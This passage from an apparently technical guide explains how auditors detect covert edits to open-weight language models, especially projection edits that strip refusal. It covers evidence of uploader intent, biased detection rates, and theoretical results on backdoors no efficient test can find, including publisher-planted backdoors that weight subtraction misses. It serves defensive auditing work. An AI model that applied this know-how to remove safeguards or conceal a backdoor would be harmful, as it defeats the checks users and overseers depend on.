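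To show that an edit removed a function, such as refusal, the auditor has to run the original and the candidate on the same prompts with the same settings. Reversing the edit provides further evidence if someone has also fine-tuned the candidate, but otherwise it just recreates the original. The auditor adds the missing component back to a copy of the fine-tuned candidate and checks whether refusals return. If they don't, the fine-tuning may be responsible for their absence. As a control, the auditor can remove an unrelated direction from a copy of the original to see whether any edit of that kind would have had the same effect.

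Evidence that an edit removed a function doesn't show that the uploader concealed the edit on purpose. The weights contain no information about what the uploader knew, and a missing declaration is only weak evidence of concealment. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models have a tag naming the parent model. If 70.4% of honest uploaders omit the tag, the likelihood ratio for a missing tag is only 1/0.704, or about 1.4, even if every dishonest uploader omits it.

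The uploader may also have had nothing to do with the edit. 10a Labs found that most people who repackage uncensored models don't make them. One repackager had converted more than 26,000 models, 364 of them uncensored. Someone who converts models on that scale could easily pass on an edited one without knowing it.

An explicit false claim, such as "unmodified copy", is much stronger evidence than failing to mention an edit. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when the weights contradict an explicit claim, and it labels a match "statistically consistent with derivation from" the parent. They regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make. Even a false claim may be an honest error, so proof of intent has to come from outside the file, such as messages or the uploader repeating the claim after being shown the difference.

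### What a clean result leaves open

In the first example, 882 of the 1,000 uploads pass the test, and one of those 882 is edited. That rate is low, but only 1% of the uploads were edited to begin with. If a model has an even chance of being edited, a clean result still leaves a 10% chance that it was. Both figures assume that the test detects 90% of covert edits, but nobody has measured the detection rate.

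Published detection rates are measured mostly on edits that their makers labelled openly. 10a Labs, for example, searched for 55 terms and crawled the accounts of 15 known producers. Models found this way come disproportionately from a few people and tools. Twenty-two accounts made 31% of the original uncensored models, and 54% of the new ones in early 2026 were made with the tool Heretic. A test can do well on such a collection by detecting patterns specific to one tool. Arp and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and found it in 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed.

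Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, relied less on labels. They linked 17,104 models to their parents and training data and identified 11,598 as uncensored, including some whose cards don't label them that way. The card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, for instance, lists a toxic training dataset but doesn't mention the model's lack of safeguards. They checked a random 84 of the models, and all were uncensored. Their definition includes models that never had safeguards, such as the base version of Mistral 7B, so 11,598 is not a count of edited models. The method also works only if the uploader recorded the parent or the data, and someone hiding an edit can leave both out.

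How far this bias distorts a detection rate depends on how many covert edits are like those in known edited models, except for being undisclosed. Suppose half of them are, and the test detects 90% of those but only 20% of the rest, which are partial, narrow or designed to pass. The overall detection rate is then 55%. If a model had an even chance of being edited before the test, a clean result leaves a 34% chance that it was edited, instead of the 10% chance if the test detected 90% of all covert edits.

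Dropping awkward cases from a trial has a similar effect. Hurtado did this with the 14 models that still refused. Arp and colleagues warn against the related practice of removing examples with uncertain labels from the test data.

Undisclosed edits can also make a test look worse than it is. Hurtado relied on published descriptions to label the 37 harmless models. If one of the five false alarms among them was really a covert edit, the true false positive rate was 4 out of 36, or 11%, instead of 14%.

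An auditor can estimate a detection rate by planting known edits in clean copies of the same model, as suggested earlier for fact edits. This rate is more relevant than a published one, but it covers only the kinds of edit the auditor thought to make.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

Better tests won't help detect some planted behaviours. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022) proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient test that only queries the classifier can detect it. For two simple kinds of network, they proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids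 of points) are hard, and the other assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

The result for testers with full access doesn't cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the result applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which isn't true of a pretrained model. Later researchers extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as far from practical.

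Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule that triggers it. The result doesn't cover closed-form edits, because the editor writes to the weights directly.

An auditor with a trusted original can still tell that somebody changed the model, because subtracting one set of weights from the other reveals a change to even one weight. The theorem applies to a tester without the original, who has to distinguish a backdoored model from one that honest training could have produced. Honest training could have produced many different sets of weights, and this tester doesn't know which one it did produce.

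Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones may not reveal what the edit does. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for arbitrary classifiers, even someone who can read the weights has no efficient way to find an input on which the two models differ. An auditor could then prove that somebody changed the model but never see it misbehave. Subtraction also misses any backdoor that the publisher planted, because the backdoor is in both sets of weights and cancels out.

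### A sample finding

A written finding should make clear which conclusions the evidence supports and which it doesn't. For an imaginary 32-layer model, it might read:

> The auditor compared the candidate's full weights with the publisher's signed release. All 64 residual writers differ, and every other tensor matches exactly. Removing one direction at full strength reproduces every difference to within rounding. On the same 30 harmful prompts, with the same settings, the original refused 28 and the candidate refused 3. This is strong evidence that a projection edit removed most refusal of harmful requests. The uploader's description, "unmodified copy", is false. The auditor did not test other kinds of refusal or search the original for backdoors, and does not know who made the edit or whether the uploader knew about it.
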